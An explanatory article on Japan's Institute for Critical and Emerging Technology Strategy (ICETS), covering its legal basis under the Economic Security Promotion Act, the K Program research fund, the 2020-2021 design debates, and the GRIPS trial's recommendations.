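# Japan's Institute for Critical and Emerging Technology Strategy (ICETS)

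## What the institute is for, and the law and research fund behind it

On 17 November 2026 the Japanese government announced the founding of the Institute for Critical and Emerging Technology Strategy (ICETS; 重要技術戦略研究所), a think tank on advanced technologies such as artificial intelligence and quantum technology. ICETS will track where these technologies are heading, advise the government on science policy and economic security, and train specialists. A research institute and two universities founded it under a government contract and registered it as a private non-profit association, according to *内閣府の重要技術シンクタンク「ICETS」設立 AI・量子の動向を分析 理事長はコマツ会長* (2026) on the news site 日本時事新聞. The state expects to pay its costs for the time being. ICETS starts work with ten staff, headed by the chairman of the construction-equipment maker Komatsu, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Establishes Think Tank on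 Advanced Tech* (2026). The science minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, called it "a core think tank".

### How Japan makes science policy

The Cabinet Office (内閣府), a ministry-level body under the prime minister, handles much of Japanese science policy. Its science secretariat ran the project that became ICETS, for years under the working name Safety and Security Think Tank. The same office serves the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (総合科学技術・イノベーション会議), which the prime minister chairs. The council's minutes (2025) for 28 November 2025 list six ministers as members, alongside academics and company executives. That meeting lasted 25 minutes, so the expert panels under the council presumably do most of the drafting.

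The council's main instrument is the Basic Plan, a five-year plan for science, technology and innovation that the government draws up under a 1995 law. The first plan, issued in July 1996, had no priority technologies. The 2001 and 2006 plans gave top priority to four fields: life sciences, information and communications, the environment, and nanotechnology with materials. Energy, manufacturing, infrastructure and "frontier" research came next. A working group of the council recounted this history in *重要技術領域検討ワーキンググループ 取りまとめ* (2025), its report on how to choose critical technology areas. Japanese planners have thus long picked priority technologies, though none of those eight fields is a security category as such.

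A Basic Plan is a Cabinet decision that gives the ministries a direction but appropriates no money and creates no legal powers, so a new institute also needs a budget and sometimes a law. The government sets out the details in a yearly strategy, on which it formally consults the council. In July 2026 the council's draft answer, *諮問第54号「統合イノベーション戦略2026について」に対する答申（案）* (2026), consisted of the draft strategy itself. The think tank goes back to the Sixth Basic Plan, of March 2021. In the Seventh, of March 2026, the government committed to starting the think tank's operations within the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.

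### Economic security: autonomy and indispensability

The government uses "economic security" to mean protecting the country from harm done through trade, supply chains and technology. The Cabinet set out its aims in a basic policy of 30 September 2022, and the Cabinet Office presented them to the planners of the Seventh Basic Plan in a slide deck, *科学技術・イノベーションと経済安全保障について* (2025). A free and open economy remains the principle, but on certain security problems the government will not rely too heavily on markets and competition and will step in with both support and regulation.

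One aim is autonomy, an economy that does not depend too much on any other country or region. The other is indispensability: Japan should gain such a lead in some advanced technologies that the rest of the world cannot do without it. (The Cabinet also wants to uphold a rules-based international order, which has less bearing on a technology institute.)

Autonomy and indispensability require different analysis. To assess autonomy, an analyst looks for places where Japan would be in trouble if a foreign supplier stopped delivering. To assess indispensability, the analyst studies other countries' imports to find materials, machines or processes that they could hardly replace if Japan stopped supplying them. In *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (January 2026), the government's expert panel on economic security law also recommended different responses: cooperation with like-minded countries where Japan depends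 on others, strict protection against leaks where Japan already leads, and a concentration on research where disruptive change is still under way.

For Japan to be indispensable, other countries must depend on it. The Cabinet Office's slides also describe the European Union's pursuit of "open strategic autonomy" and American reviews of supply chains, and if these efforts succeed, those partners will need Japan less. Japan can be both autonomous and indispensable only where its partners accept a dependence that it would try to get rid of at home, or where they have no real alternative. Finding such cases is a large part of what the government wants from a think tank.

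### The Economic Security Promotion Act

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Economic Security Promotion Act on 11 May 2022. It has four pillars, which came into operation in stages. The expert panel's January 2026 report gives a fair idea of their size:

- **Critical goods.** The government designates goods that the country cannot do without and subsidises companies to make them, stockpile them or develop substitutes. By December 2025 the list had 16 entries, including fertiliser, semiconductors, permanent magnets and rocket parts. The government had budgeted about 2.55 trillion yen and approved 135 company plans.
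- **Infrastructure.** Operators of essential services must notify the government before they install important equipment or outsource its maintenance, so that officials can check for foreign sabotage risks. The rules covered 257 operators in 15 sectors, which filed 972 notifications in fiscal year 2024.
- **Advanced technology.** The state funds research, brings researchers together with possible users in government, and can commission studies of which technologies matter.
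- **Secret patents.** The government can hold back publication of a patent application if the invention is sensitive. The prime minister had carried out 90 security reviews by March 2025.

ICETS belongs to the technology pillar. The other three pillars also need analysis, especially of supply chains, but the Act's provision for an outside research body is in the technology chapter and covers only technology.

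### What counts as a specified critical technology

The chapter turns on the term "specified critical technology" (特定重要技術). The government's guidelines of September 2022 define it in two stages. The first stage is a broad class of "advanced technologies", meaning leading-edge technologies that could become important for keeping daily life and the economy going. An advanced technology becomes a specified critical one if at least one of these events could endanger the state and its people:

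1. outsiders improperly use the technology itself;
2. outsiders improperly use information that goes into its research and development;
3. Japan relies on outsiders for goods or services that use the technology, and can no longer count on having them because of something done from outside.

This summary comes from *シンクタンク機能事業（概要）* (2022), a progress report by the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies (GRIPS), the policy school that ran the think tank's trial.

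One useful example for judging the definition is a technology the government has listed for support since August 2023, which aims to make magnets without heavy rare earths stronger and more resistant to heat. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium keep the magnets in electric motors from weakening as they get hot, and most of the supply comes from China. Few people would deny that such magnets are an advanced technology the economy may come to need. Permanent magnets are already on the list of critical goods.

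Dependence on outsiders is a difficult ground for including the new magnets. The condition concerns goods that use the new technology, but Japan now depends on the heavy rare earths in the old kind of magnet. The new magnets would meet the condition only if Japan came to buy them abroad, someone cut off the supply, and the shortage was bad enough to endanger the country. That is plausible, given how many machines contain a motor, but nobody can measure it today.

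Misuse of the technology by outsiders makes a weaker case. A stolen manufacturing process would hurt Japanese companies, but an official would still have to show damage beyond lost sales, perhaps because the same magnets are useful in weapons. Misuse of research data hardly applies to magnets. It fits government-funded work on cyber defence much better, because researchers there may handle information about weaknesses in real networks.

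The magnets qualify because of a hypothetical danger, and many other products could qualify in the same way. The definition rests on a possible danger (おそれ) and sets no threshold for how likely or how large that danger must be. This breadth is probably sensible for a law about technologies that do not exist yet. When the expert panel drew up a separate list of critical technology areas in January 2026, it similarly thought it unwise to name individual technologies in advance, because breakthroughs can come suddenly. But the law's definition gives officials little help in deciding which fifty technologies to fund.

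The 2022 guidelines list 20 broad fields in which specified critical technologies may lie, from biotechnology and artificial intelligence to hypersonics and advanced materials. To narrow these down, the prime minister is to draw up a research policy and have studies done, with the help of a think tank. Article 64 of the Act is the legal basis for that help.

### Article 64, step by step

The article begins with the prime minister, who has to carry out the investigation and research needed to promote specified critical technologies and put the results to good use. The prime minister may then commission all or part of this work from someone else. The contractor has to be a legal entity, and it has to be able to:

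1. do specialist research on advanced technologies, covering both research trends and social and economic conditions, in Japan and abroad;
2. collect, organise and store information about them;
3. work with research institutes and other relevant organisations at home and abroad;
4. keep information secure.

Once commissioned, the contractor becomes a "specified critical technology research institution" (特定重要技術調査研究機関). It may ask ministries for the information and materials it needs for the work. The article allows the heads of the ministries to provide them but does not require it. The contractor's officers and staff have a statutory duty not to leak or misappropriate, without good reason, any secret they learn through the work, and this duty continues after they leave. The Cabinet Office reproduced the 2022 wording in a handout on the think tank's role under the Act, *経済安全保障推進法上の特定重要技術調査研究機関としても期待される安全•安心シンクタンクの役割*.

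In its 2022 guidelines, which GRIPS quoted in its report, the Cabinet said that the research is properly the state's own job, but that technology keeps changing and has to be followed continuously over the medium and long term. The prime minister needs a contractor, by the Cabinet's reasoning, because the civil service would run into limits if it did this alone. The Cabinet also warned that a think tank takes time to grow, and expected this one to concentrate at first on analysis for the research fund.

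Any competent research institute could argue that it has the first three abilities. Security is harder, particularly for universities, because they depend on openness. In slides from March 2025, the Cabinet Office raised the possibility that some universities cannot secure sensitive work on campus, and suggested doing it at a separate site.

Article 64 does not create an institute or give one a budget, and its wording does not limit the prime minister to a single contractor. GRIPS suggested in 2022 that several organisations might share the role, or that an organisation might handle only one field of technology.

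### The K Program

The K Program (経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム) funds the development of these technologies. It supports advanced research that could serve both civilian and public purposes and in which the government thinks markets invest too little. GRIPS's examples of public purposes range from faster disaster response to early warning of hypersonic missiles. The government looks ten years ahead but wants projects to move towards practical use within about five years.

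The fund began with 250 billion yen from the supplementary budget for fiscal year 2021. A second supplementary budget, for fiscal year 2022, brought it to 500 billion yen, and the expert panel gave the same total in January 2026. This total is about a fifth of what the government had budgeted for critical goods. Two public agencies manage the money. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) works with the education ministry, and the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) works with the industry ministry.

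A technology reaches the fund through a long chain of committees:

1. A working group of experts and then a programme council, on which experts sit with ministry officials, prepare a "research and development vision". This document lists the technologies that the fund will support.
2. The National Security Council discusses the economic security side. Two ministerial councils, one for economic security and one for innovation strategy, then adopt the vision in a joint meeting.
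3. The Cabinet Office and the education and industry ministries turn the list into research plans. By March 2025 they had made 42 plans out of 50 technologies.
4. JST and NEDO invite proposals from universities and companies. They had accepted 121 by the end of 2025.
5. While a project runs, a council of researchers, officials and companies steers it towards actual users. Its members have the same duty of secrecy as civil servants, which lets ministries tell them about sensitive needs.

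The first vision, from September 2022, listed 27 technologies. Ministers added 23 in August 2023 and one more, on making better use of fertiliser ingredients, in March 2025. Divided evenly, the fund would provide a little under 10 billion yen for each of the 51 technologies.

A think tank advises at the first of these steps, while the vision is still being drafted. Under the draft operating guidelines of August 2022, the programme council weighs the think tank's findings alongside the ministries' needs and ideas, university research, start-ups, the national strategies for AI and quantum technology, and developments abroad. GRIPS, which then supplied the findings, described them as one factor among several. That seems right, because ICETS will advise the people who draft a list for ministers, and it will compete for their attention with ministries promoting their own programmes.

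The institute's late start also limits its influence. Ministers had chosen all 51 technologies before ICETS existed, and JST and NEDO had already picked many of the research teams. That leaves the institute to advise on revisions to the list and on the programme's next stage, which officials were still debating in autumn 2026.

### Candidate for the Article 64 role

The Cabinet Office has had ICETS in mind for the Article 64 role from early on. *安全・安心に関するシンクタンクの基本設計* (2023), its April 2023 plan, lists as the think tank's first mission advising the K Program and building the analytical capacity to accept commissions under the Act. The Cabinet Office's December 2025 summary of the project, *重要技術戦略研究所（仮称）（安全・安心に関するシンクタンク）*, calls the institute a "leading candidate" (主要な候補) for the role. According to the Cabinet Office's outline of the plan that won the public tender, *重要技術戦略研究所（仮称）（安全・安心に関するシンクタンク）に係る採択機関*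 (2025), the state would fund the institute at first, and such commissions are a possible extra source of income.

The founding of ICETS did not settle whether it would be commissioned under the Act. On 18 November 2026, 日本時事新聞 still described it as a leading candidate and mentioned no appointment. Without a commission, ICETS cannot use the Act's channel for requesting information from ministries, and its staff are not under the Act's duty of secrecy. Contracts can also impose confidentiality, and ministries can still share information within the ordinary rules. But analysts who work only from published sources will have trouble telling the government much about its own vulnerabilities.

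In June 2026 the Diet amended the Act, and the government will now set up a general economic security think tank, separate from ICETS, inside the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a public research body. The amendment also widens the range of research funds to which ministers can attach the kind of steering council that the K Program uses. In the Cabinet Secretariat's record of the debate, *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について*, the economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, says the RIETI think tank would answer urgent government requests and combine expertise in diplomacy, intelligence, defence, economics and technology. She says ICETS would be a private body that deals only with technology, works closely with universities and trains people.

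Despite this clear division on paper, the two may well overlap in practice, because the expert panel's suggested topics for the RIETI think tank include trends in advanced technology at home and abroad, which is the core of ICETS's work. The panel wanted the two to merge in the near future to avoid spreading people and money too thinly. Onoda told the lower house in May 2026 that the government would watch how both performed and look into a merger promptly. In June, when ICETS did not yet exist, the upper house's Cabinet committee called on the government to prevent duplicated research and start studying the merger without delay.

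## 2020 to 2021: the case for a new government think tank

The plan for ICETS dates from 21 January 2020, when the government's ministerial council for innovation strategy adopted a policy paper, *「安全・安心」の実現に向けた科学技術・イノベーションの方向性*. The title pairs *anzen* (safety) with *anshin* (peace of mind). The ministers took both words broadly and worried about earthquakes, typhoons, ageing infrastructure, terrorism, cyberattacks and technology leaking to foreign militaries. To keep the scope manageable, they included only threats that science could help reduce and that were large enough for the state to deal with. The term "economic security" does not appear in the paper or in the expert report that followed in April 2021, although the Cabinet Office later put it first among the think tank's missions.

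### Know, nurture, use, protect

The ministers divided the work into four tasks. The government has to *know* which threats Japan faces, which technologies could counter them and which could become threats themselves. It has to *nurture* the technologies it needs, *use* them in practice, and *protect* them from leaking abroad. The Cabinet's innovation strategy of June 2018 already included the four tasks and a promise to strengthen "think tank functions", as Cabinet Office slides from December 2018 show. In 2020 the ministers went further and asked for a lasting new setup, different from the think tanks Japan already had.

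They wanted it mainly for the first task. They said the government had no adequate way to track its ministries' needs, current research and the technologies available. They proposed to collect the ministries' needs, catalogue technologies from universities, research institutes and companies, and have people with good technical judgement match the two. They noted that the United States gathers such information through several channels, including the Defense Science Board, the research programmes of the defence agency DARPA and the setting of technical standards.

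Matching alone would not get a technology into service. Disaster equipment, for example, often has no buyer except the state and local governments, and it sits idle most of the time, so companies have little reason to develop it. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, a member of the government's advisory panel on safety and security raised this problem in November 2019 and asked how research results would reach users.

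The ministers listed foreign takeovers, visiting students and researchers, the hiring of retired Japanese engineers, and hacking as sources of leaks. They also feared that strict controls would put off talented foreigners. Eight days later, CISTEC, a Japanese centre for security export control, pointed out that this part overlapped considerably with proposals a trade policy panel had published in October 2019. The think tank so came from at least two policy agendas, disaster technology and export control, which may be why its subject was so wide.

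### A working group of seven

The nine-member safety panel discussed the think tank on 20 December 2019 and disagreed about whether Japan needed a new organisation. One member thought that safety projects kept failing because no organisation was in charge of them. Another wanted to pool the resources of existing bodies instead of founding a new one. A third warned that people who were good at judging technology would achieve little without a budget and authority. The published minutes do not name the speakers. The panel nevertheless approved a working group to design the think tank, and set up the group on 9 March 2020.

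The group's chairman, Atsushi Sunami, was an adviser to the president of GRIPS, which later ran the trial, and a GRIPS vice-president was also a member. Two members came from existing technology analysis centres, one of them Tomohiro Nakayama, who later took a post at ICETS. The others were a cybersecurity researcher, a business school professor and a fellow of a private research institute. Under its founding notice, the group met in private and in principle published nothing about its discussions. It held four meetings in a year, the first by correspondence and the last jointly with the safety panel. It reported in April 2021 in *国及び国民の安全・安心の確保に向けた科学技術の活用に必要なシンクタンク機能に関する検討結果報告書*.

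By then the government had already decided to create the think tank. A January 2021 draft of the Sixth Basic Plan scheduled it to start work in fiscal 2021 and become an organisation around fiscal 2023. The Cabinet adopted the plan on 26 March with the same dates. The working group's report is therefore better evidence of what the government wanted from a think tank than of whether Japan needed one.

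### Why outside the ministries?

The working group argued for an outside body mainly on staffing grounds. Officials change posts regularly, so they cannot follow a technology for years or match specialists' depth of knowledge. Researchers at national institutes have that depth, but each knows only a narrow field. A draft summary of March 2021 added that limits on government budgets and posts made it hard to build a stable team inside a ministry. The group also found no government think tank that focused on safety and security.

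Japan did have government bodies that analysed technology:

- The Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS) belongs to JST, the research funding agency. It had about 70 staff, some on loan from universities and companies. About 70% held doctorates and 90% had a scientific or technical background. CRDS surveys research and policy at home and abroad and writes proposals for the government. Its overview reports cover whole fields, such as life sciences or nanotechnology and materials, as a Japanese science weekly described in November 2021.
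- The Technology Strategy Center (TSC) belongs to NEDO, the industrial technology agency. Its staff of about 80 drafted strategies for industrial, energy and environmental technology and planned large research projects, working closely with the officials in charge.
- The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) belongs to the education ministry. It compiles national science indicators and a "science map" of research areas that attract international attention. The Sixth Basic Plan used the map to report that Japan took part in 274 such areas, or 30% of them.

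The working group gave staff numbers and methods for CRDS and TSC but left NISTEP out of its survey. That is odd, since the Basic Plan relied on NISTEP's figures.

Strengthening one of the existing bodies might have been enough. CRDS, at least, is hard to dismiss as too specialised, since it had units for four broad areas of technology, one for science policy and one for foreign developments. Staff turnover is not a clear argument for a new body either, because the working group expected that body to borrow people from ministries and companies too.

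The existing centres were weaker at identifying what government bodies needed. CRDS chose topics from its own work plan, and TSC served industrial policy. A think tank on safety has to find out what the police, the coast guard or the defence ministry cannot currently do, and some of the answers will be secret. The working group named 16 ministries and agencies as possible partners, but none of the three centres had a mandate to gather needs from all of them.

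The government could have given CRDS that mandate, along with secure premises and more posts. A decent argument against this is that JST now manages part of the K Program's money, so a think tank inside JST would be recommending technologies for its own parent to fund. But the working group's report did not compare this option with creating a new body. It described what the existing centres did and concluded that the new body should be a hub for their information. The group made a good case for a new *function*, the word it used throughout, but a much weaker one for a new organisation, particularly as CRDS and TSC had some 150 staff between them and ICETS is starting with ten.

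### What the group took from America

For models, the working group looked at four American organisations and collected these figures:

| Organisation | People | Money per year | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | up to 50 members, about 300 outside experts | $3.7 million (spending) | Department of Defense |
| RAND Corporation | about 1,950 | $393 million (income, 2019) | federal government, about 80% |
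| National Academy of Sciences | about 2,350 members | $452.6 million (income, 2019) | federal government, about 50% |
| American Association for the Advancement of Science | about 10 million members | $111 million (income, 2018) | publications, about 50% |

(The 10 million must be a mistake for the combined membership of the association's 262 affiliated societies.)

The Defense Science Board and RAND are the most useful comparison because they advise on security in such different ways. The board is a Pentagon committee of retired leaders from the military, government and industry. It advises the defence secretary and other senior officials directly, which makes its advice easy to act on. It needs only the equivalent of four full-time staff because outside experts supply much of the technical knowledge.

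RAND began in 1946 as an air force project and became independent two years later. Its large permanent staff includes economists, sociologists and lawyers as well as scientists, and more than half of its researchers have a master's degree or doctorate. It runs four research centres for the federal government under long-term arrangements, and also has a graduate school that can award doctorates. The government pays RAND for individual projects, whereas the board has a standing budget.

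The working group did not recommend copying either. It noted that American think tanks gain experience of policymaking by employing former ministers and senior officials between spells in government. Japan would have to find that experience another way. The group liked the idea of a graduate school, where officials and company employees might one day take degrees. It also mentioned that some American organisations protect their objectivity by refusing work from companies above a certain size.

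The budget suggested a body like the Defense Science Board. The Cabinet Office's budget sheet, *令和3年度行政事業レビューシート* (2021), shows 28.6 million yen for the project in fiscal 2020, of which officials spent only 38%, and 300 million yen for fiscal 2021 (a little under 3 million dollars at the time). RAND's income was more than a hundred times as large. Yet the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, a private think tank, later described the planned institute as comparable to RAND. That may fairly describe the ambition, but an institute with a budget the size of the board's needs hundreds of willing outside experts and direct access to decision-makers, as the board has.

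### From a question to a policy

The working group built its design around what it called an intelligence cycle:

1. The government and the think tank discuss threats and technologies, and the government sets a question. The think tank can also propose one.
2. Analysts study the question and draft advice.
3. The ministries turn the advice into research programmes or other policies. What they learn can lead to a new question.

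The relevant ministries were to take part from the start so that they would feel some obligation to act at the end. This is sensible, because the people who commission think tank reports have often moved on by the time the reports are finished. But it also lets the ministries keep awkward questions off the list early on, which is presumably why the group wanted the think tank to be able to raise its own questions.

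To run the cycle, the think tank would conduct analysis, serve as a hub for information and contacts, and recruit and train specialists. The group expected the hardest part of the analysis to be "framing", the initial work of turning a ministry's vague worry into a question that can be researched.

If the fire agency asked for a faster way to find people in collapsed buildings, for example, an analyst would first have to work out what is slow at present, because researchers could not search a catalogue of technologies for such a request. The analyst might conclude that rescuers need to detect breathing through a metre of concrete. Radar specialists and quantum sensor researchers could then judge whether they had anything to offer. If they found a promising sensor, the analyst would also have to ask whether a foreign military would want it, and therefore whether Japan should protect it.

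At the safety panel's August 2020 meeting, members asked how finely the think tank should divide up needs and technologies, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. A need such as "natural disasters" is too broad to match with particular technologies, while a list of every component would be unmanageably long. The working group offered no rule and suggested that the think tank learn by trial and error during its start-up period.

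### Close to government, but independent

The report sets seven requirements for the think tank:

1. people with varied and advanced knowledge, including some from government;
2. communication with society, as openly as security allows;
3. governance that keeps policy advice steady;
4. service to the public interest, objectivity based on evidence, and no conflicts of interest;
5. stable funding from the government, possibly with company money as well;
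6. a shared understanding of the background to each question, access to the necessary information, and secure handling of it;
7. speed and practical effect.

The difficult part of this list is combining independence with close contact with the government. The group wanted the think tank to have a relationship of both trust and tension with the ministries. The government would pay for the think tank, set most of its questions, give it sensitive information and lend it staff. Under the group's proposal, analysts would work independently once they had a question, and the think tank would screen borrowed staff for conflicts of interest.

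The fourth requirement in the March 2021 draft included "neutrality". The final report replaced this with "objectivity based on evidence", though its description of the supervisory board still refers to neutral activity. Objectivity is probably the more honest promise, because an institute that works on the government's questions can report the evidence faithfully but can hardly be neutral about whose problems it studies.

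The supervisory board, or "Safety and Security Board", would consist of outside experts in science and policy. It would receive the government's questions, set the analysts' general direction, and deliver the advice in its own name. Below it, a chief executive would lead several programme managers who had knowledge across fields and a good reputation among researchers. Each manager would run a team of specialists in a threat and specialists in the relevant technologies. The March draft also included coordinators in these teams, along with staff to handle contacts with foreign think tanks.

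Mixed teams respond directly to the gap between needs and technologies, and are probably the best idea in the design. It is more doubtful that the board would guarantee independence, because it would be the government's point of contact while also protecting the analysts from the government. The working group did not settle who would appoint the board's members or whether the think tank could publish findings that a ministry disliked, and much would depend on both.

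The safety panel was more worried about staffing. Its members said that Japan has few people who know both research and industry and can mediate between them, and that prestige would not attract such people without good pay. At the final meeting in March 2021, they added that young researchers would have to see the think tank as a good career move, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The report contains no salary scale or target for the number of staff.

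### Three years for a job of decades

The working group warned that comparable organisations had needed decades to accumulate knowledge, train people and learn from their mistakes. It still kept to the government's timetable, with a launch in fiscal 2021, trial work until the end of fiscal 2022, and then a review and a permanent organisation around fiscal 2023. That timetable is consistent with the warning if founding the organisation only starts this long process. But two years of trial work could show little about the quality of the organisation's advice beyond whether the cycle ran at all.

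The Sixth Basic Plan included a date for founding the think tank among its targets for a resilient society. It also committed the government to a mechanism for feeding the think tank's advice into research programmes and funding. This second commitment mattered more because it would give the advice some influence over spending, and it came before the K Program had a budget.

ICETS was founded more than two and a half years later than planned. The working group had not said what legal form the organisation should take, and by November 2022 the Cabinet Office was reporting that the trial had exposed problems with the think tank's legal form, role and recruitment.

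## 2021 to 2023: a two-year trial at a policy graduate school

GRIPS ran the think tank on a trial basis for the Cabinet Office in fiscal 2021 and 2022. It had already been the only bidder for a small test in fiscal 2020, a case study on infectious diseases and cybersecurity that cost 10.8 million yen. According to the Cabinet Office's 2021 budget sheet, an outside reviewer objected that the intended result, "acquiring a think tank function", was so vague that the open tender was really a negotiated contract. The office then chose the contractor for the main trial by comparing written proposals. Several companies attended the briefing, but again only GRIPS applied, as the office noted in its next budget sheet, *令和4年度行政事業レビューシート* (2022).

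The main trial was easy to pass. The Cabinet Office scored each year as 1 or 0. The criterion for a 1 was that the think tank function had started up in fiscal 2021 and that it had produced research in fiscal 2022. The trial also had no comparison, such as giving the same questions to CRDS, JST's existing analysis centre. It could therefore show how this kind of work goes in practice and where it stalls, but it could show little about whether a new body would do it better than an existing one.

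### Twenty fields and three closer studies

The Cabinet Office set the subjects. GRIPS had to survey 20 fields of technology broadly and study three areas more closely: health, cybersecurity, and sea and space. The office considered the government's needs in these three especially important. The 20 fields, which GRIPS listed in its October 2022 progress report, fall roughly into four groups:

- biotechnology, medicine and public health (including genomics), and brain-computer interfaces;
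- AI and machine learning, advanced computing, semiconductors, data science, quantum information science, communications networks, and cybersecurity;
- advanced manufacturing, robotics, advanced materials, energy and energy storage, and sensors for surveillance and positioning;
- space, the sea, transport, hypersonics, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) technology.

In the broad survey, researchers looked at threats, foreign governments' strategies, research at home and abroad, and Japan's strengths and weaknesses. The more detailed studies roughly followed the "intelligence cycle" from the 2021 expert report but had no supervisory board. Each team started from a problem set by the government, matched users' needs with technologies, and recommended which technologies Japan should develop and protect.

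Takashi Shiraishi, a professor emeritus at GRIPS, was in charge of the project, and Atsushi Sunami, who had chaired the expert working group, helped to run it. Most of the study leaders had their main jobs elsewhere. For example, a public policy professor at the University of Tokyo led the work on space, and a medical school professor led that on health. The senior full-time staff were mainly current or former officials of the industry, education and finance ministries. GRIPS also took on young research fellows from fields such as security studies and public health.

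The three leaders of the broad survey came from faculties of global studies, international studies, and economics and management. Their backgrounds suited them better to comparing national strategies than to judging whether a quantum sensor will work. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of a March 2023 public meeting on the results, one presenter said the team had learned that judging technology takes a very high level of expertise.

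The researchers relied on published sources, interviews and commissioned studies. They exchanged views with Japan's existing analysis centres and with foreign organisations such as RAND, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. In October 2022 and February 2023 they briefed almost all the ministries and used the discussions to revise their final report. One presenter pointed out in March that published sources become less informative as a technology nears practical use, because its developers hide more of what they are doing. Outside analysts therefore lose sight of a technology just when it starts to matter for security.

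### What the closer studies recommended

The **health** team worked through imagined crises from outbreak to detection, diagnosis and treatment. It concluded that Japan needed to shorten the time between detection and diagnosis and have a range of countermeasures ready. It recommended portable detectors for CBRN agents, which the police or armed forces could use at airports and private operators could install in railway stations and stadiums. Most of its other proposals were for vaccines and drugs.

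One was a vaccine made of replicating RNA. An ordinary mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for a viral protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Replicating RNA also includes instructions for copying itself inside the cell, so a much smaller dose may be enough. That would let a factory supply more people from the same amount of material. In a pandemic, the extra supply could matter as much as the vaccine's effectiveness.

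The rest of the list was uneven. GRIPS favoured vaccines grown in plants because producers could make large quantities quickly. It included the Tokyo strain of the old tuberculosis vaccine BCG as a possible "universal vaccine", but noted that this needed scientific evidence. It also listed an oral smallpox drug, but left open how likely a smallpox attack would have to be to justify having the drug ready.

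The **sea and space** teams had a clearer problem to solve: how to know what is happening in the waters around Japan. The sea team listed what needed protection, including people, shipping and food supplies. It then compared the ideal response to each threat with existing technology and looked for ways to fill the gaps. The space team looked for satellites that could help.

Their proposals included a new system for tracking ships. Ships already broadcast their identity and position by radio, using the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but coastal stations can receive these signals only within a limited range. The successor system, VDES, can carry more data in both directions, and satellites can extend its range far out to sea. This would help the coast guard as well as shipping companies, which could use it to plan routes, run ships autonomously and give crews internet access. GRIPS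 thought internet access might make it easier to recruit sailors.

But a poacher can switch the transmitter off, so GRIPS also recommended satellites that pick up radio signals or use radar, which works through cloud. If a ship appears on a radar image but is not broadcasting, the coast guard has a reason to investigate. For underwater surveillance, the teams proposed a "curtain" of sensor cables, long-range underwater drones and unmanned patrol vessels powered by wind, sun or tides.

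The **cybersecurity** team wanted Japan to capture more malicious software and have several organisations analyse it together. It recommended decoy computers to attract attackers, monitoring of the dark web, and better ways to trace attacks to their source. Companies could also use these methods, for example to find out which competitor had received their stolen trade secrets.

The team also recommended work on post-quantum cryptography. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve but a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum methods run on ordinary hardware and use problems that cryptographers expect to be hard for quantum computers too. Governments need these methods before such a quantum computer exists, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them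 later.

### The broad survey: where Japan might still lead

The broad survey's conclusions were much more general. GRIPS thought Japan would struggle to gain an overall lead in the current generation of AI and quantum technology. It suggested investing early in the next generation of quantum and communications technology, and in work that cuts across fields. It also pointed to Japan's traditional strengths in advanced materials, robotics and advanced computing, and stressed that these technologies were useful in other fields.

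The advice about older strengths fits the government's aim of making Japan indispensable. A Japanese company that makes a material every chip factory needs could be hard to replace even if all the leading AI companies are foreign. The advice about the next generation is riskier, because today's leading countries are also investing in it, usually with more money. In its summary, GRIPS did not rank the 20 fields or say which quantum technologies deserved the early investment, so a ministry would have had trouble turning this part of the advice into a budget.

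The best explanation for the difference probably came from one of the March presenters, who said that there was an enormous amount of material when starting from the technologies, but that a clear path appeared when starting from needs. The sea and space teams knew what the coast guard was trying to do and could name specific equipment, while the broad survey had only a list of fields to start from. Needs are also hard to obtain. A panellist at the same meeting said that few people in Japan can state them, because those on the front line are too busy to think about what they will need tomorrow.

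### What reached policy

In its October 2022 report, GRIPS attributed the technology fields and the ideas about think tanks in government documents from July 2022 onwards to its work in the trial.

This claim is weak for the 20 fields. They appeared in the September 2022 guidelines, but the government's own slides from July label them as the fields of the GRIPS survey, and GRIPS had received the list from the Cabinet Office. Their appearance in the guidelines therefore doesn't show whether the research was good.

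The list also had a smaller role than the press coverage suggested. Under the guidelines, the 20 fields were a flexible starting point for studying technologies. Ministers chose what to fund separately, in the research visions of the K Program. The Japan Times (2022) had reported that Japan would "focus on" technology from 20 sectors, and mentioned the planned 500 billion yen fund alongside this.

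The first of these visions, of 16 September 2022, is a better test. According to its draft text, the planners used the 20 fields as one reference. They picked out AI, quantum technology, robotics, sensors and energy, and looked for uses at sea, in air and space, in cyberspace and in biology. The 27 technologies that they chose compare with GRIPS's recommendations as follows:

| GRIPS's closer studies | First K Program vision |
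|---|---|
| Ship tracking by satellite VDES | Next-generation data sharing to upgrade AIS |
| Sensor cables from the seabed to the surface | Advanced sensing from the surface to the seabed |
| Quantum sensors under water | Quantum and other advanced sensors under water |
| Long-range underwater drones | Smaller and lighter underwater drones; launch and recovery with little or no crew |
| Constellations of small satellites | High-performance small satellites; constellations that run themselves |
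| Radar satellites | No match (infrared sensors instead) |
| Detecting and tracing cyberattacks | No direct match (AI security, checks for hidden functions in hardware and software, hybrid clouds) |
| Post-quantum cryptography | No match |
| Vaccines and drugs | No match (advanced instruments such as biomolecule sequencers) |

The overlap at sea is striking, and GRIPS observed that the vision covered sea and space to a considerable extent. But ten of the 27 technologies concern drones and aircraft, which none of the closer studies covered. The planners also did not necessarily reject the items missing from the vision. They wanted the fund to fill gaps, and the government was already paying for vaccine development under a separate strategy.

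Even the close matches do not prove influence. Japan's 2018 ocean plan, which the planners quoted, already called for better collection and sharing of information about the sea. The Cabinet Office had picked sea and space for GRIPS because it thought them important, so the planners and the researchers started from the same priorities. The planners also had other advisers. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes from November 2022, a JST committee on advanced technology also worked on the K Program.

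The timing doesn't establish whether GRIPS influenced the vision. GRIPS delivered its progress report a month after ministers adopted the vision, and didn't present its findings to the K Program's council until 8 February 2023. But it had completed a full year of research by the spring of 2022 and had talked to ministries during that work, so its ideas could easily have reached the planners earlier. Stronger evidence would be a draft that changed after a GRIPS briefing, or a technology that only GRIPS had proposed.

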